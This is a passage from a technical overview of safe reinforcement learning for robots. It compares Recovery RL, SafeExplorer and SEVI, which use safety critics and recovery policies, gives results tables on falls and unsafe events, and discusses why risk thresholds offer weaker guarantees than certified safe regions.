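The critic needs examples of violations to learn to recognize them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these beforehand, for instance by steering the robot towards obstacles. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, although the main experiments used 20,000. The method did much worse without pretraining on these examples.

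When the recovery policy acts, the outcome is stored in the training data with the action the task policy proposed, rather than the action executed. The task policy therefore learns what happens when it proposes a dangerous action, as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block task.

The researchers compared methods by successes per violation. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method across six simulations, and 3 times as high on a real surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to escape.

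### SafeExplorer: learning from runs with two drivers

Recovery can also distort what the main policy learns. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular training method, assumes that the policy it is improving chose every action in its data. If a recovery policy catches a stumbling robot, PPO may update the main policy as if it had made the catch. The usual correction weights each action by how likely the main policy was to choose it relative to the recovery policy. This doesn't work when the recovery policy is deterministic, because a deterministic policy has no probability density over actions.

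Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the recovery actions out of the policy update. The gradient, the direction in which to change the main policy's parameters, becomes

E [ (Σ_{t : s_t in the safe region} ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)) · R ],

where R is the total discounted reward of the run, including the recovery steps. The probability of a run is a product with one factor per action. The factors for recovery actions do not depend on the main policy's parameters, so they disappear from the derivative. The formula therefore gives the correct gradient for a robot that has the recovery policy available.

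Leaving out these steps also removes information about what to do near the edge of the safe region. SafeExplorer replaces some of it in two ways:

- It calculates the value of a state where recovery begins from what actually happened. If the robot returns after 10 steps to a state worth 100, the starting state is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90, at a discount factor of 0.99.
- It trains the main policy to imitate recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

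The safe region here consists of the states in which the robot's height and tilt are close enough to those of its normal upright pose. During training, the region grows on a steady schedule from an initial size to a final size, both set by the designer, whereas SafeMDP's region grows only when measurements justify it.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, which runs in a plane; the four-legged Ant; and a model of the Go1 robot dog. They trained each method ten times on each robot. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard algorithms for expected-cost limits, were allowed 0.05 falls per episode.

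| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Reward, Ant | Falls, Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 76 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

SafeExplorer's final reward on HalfCheetah was 3,855, compared with 2,768 for CPO and 2,743 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Go1 it was 5,509, the highest of any method. SafeExplorer was not always the safest, since CPO fell about as rarely on Ant and all three methods were about equally safe on HalfCheetah.

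The Go1 results show that a method can far exceed its budget in practice. CPO ended up with 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its budget, and fell more often in training than PPO, which had no budget. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays within its budget, but the neural-network methods that people use on robots have no such proof.

Recovery RL originally used a different kind of learning algorithm, so the second row is not a fair test of it. The row does show that relabelling works poorly with PPO, at least when the recovery policy is unreliable. On Ant, 8.7% of SafeExplorer's recoveries ended in a fall. All ten runs there reached the target reward with imitation of only successful recoveries, but at most two did without it.

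These counts exclude falls during the recovery policy's training. Including them reduces SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. On Ant, this implies about 18,000 falls before the main training began. The method looks much better if the recovery policy already exists or can be reused many times. A poor recovery policy can be worse than none, and on another simulated walker, poor ones led to about three times as many falls as PPO.

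### SEVI: unfamiliar actions also trigger recovery

A safety critic may assign low risk even to an action unlike anything in its training data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore uses a critic that estimates both the risk and its own uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if either estimate reaches its threshold.

The critic is a neural network that estimates the risk, the variance of the noise in the risk data, and the strength of the evidence. The uncertainty is the variance divided by the strength of the evidence. If the variance is 0.9 and the strength of the evidence is 1, the uncertainty is 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.45 used in one of the experiments. If the strength is 4, the uncertainty falls to 0.225, and the robot may go ahead as long as the risk is also low enough.

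This resembles the pessimistic region because the robot avoids what it is uncertain about. But a Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from the kernel and the measured locations, while SEVI's network has to learn to estimate uncertainty, and its estimates can be wrong. SEVI also has no counterpart to the optimistic region, so nothing directs the robot to gather evidence that would make a rejected action acceptable.

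Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. They trained the recovery policy on 150 to 200 examples in which a person steered the robot away from failure. The tasks were removing the middle block from a stack, fitting a nut over a peg, and plugging in a USB connector. The first two were simulated, and the third used a real robot arm, with three sessions of three hours each per method. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run, with the final success rate in brackets.

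| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| Ordinary critic, recovery on risk | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| SEVI, recovery on risk only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| SEVI, recovery on risk or uncertainty | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

All three versions with recovery used the same recovery policy, so the differences in their results come from how each one decided when to intervene. With only the risk threshold, SEVI did no better than the ordinary critic. The improvement came from intervening when the critic was uncertain, and it was largest on the real robot, where unsafe events fell from about one every five minutes to one every twelve minutes.

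The critic still missed many failures. On the USB task, it detected 82% of unsafe runs under familiar conditions, but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables.

### Why a risk threshold is not a way back

Before the agent enters a state, SafeMDP certifies a complete way back, and δ bounds the probability of error over the whole run. A recovery system lets the robot proceed when a network predicts that the risk is acceptable, even though the robot may have no way back. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that their method protects the robot if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk. They prove neither condition and leave formal guarantees to future work.

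A threshold on a critic's predicted risk differs from Moldovan and Abbeel's return probability p because they calculate a *lower bound* on the chance of returning, given the agent's beliefs, while a critic's estimate can be wrong in either direction. Like learned recovery methods, GoSafeOpt switches to a backup controller, but only one it has already tested from a nearby state.

The thresholds are not very strict either. For the USB task, SEVI's risk threshold was 0.65, so the robot could take an action with a predicted risk of 0.6 if the critic was confident. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not guarantee zero violations. SafeExplorer's theorems concern the policy update and the expected reward, and none bounds the number of falls.

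These methods work on robots for which nobody can calculate a certified region, and that is the best argument for them. SEVI's robot has two cameras, each with 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, so each observation contains more than 98,000 numbers. A grid over such observations is infeasible, and nobody could say how much safety can change per unit of distance between two images. The learned methods need no Lipschitz constant L and no norm bound. For a robot learning to plug in a connector, going from 56 unsafe events to 15 is a real improvement, and a person can reset the robot after each one.

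However, the designer has to supply other things, such as examples of failures, a working recovery policy and suitable thresholds. The designer can collect failures from a robot arm or an accurate enough simulator, but not from a rover like Spirit on Mars, where the first failure may end the mission.
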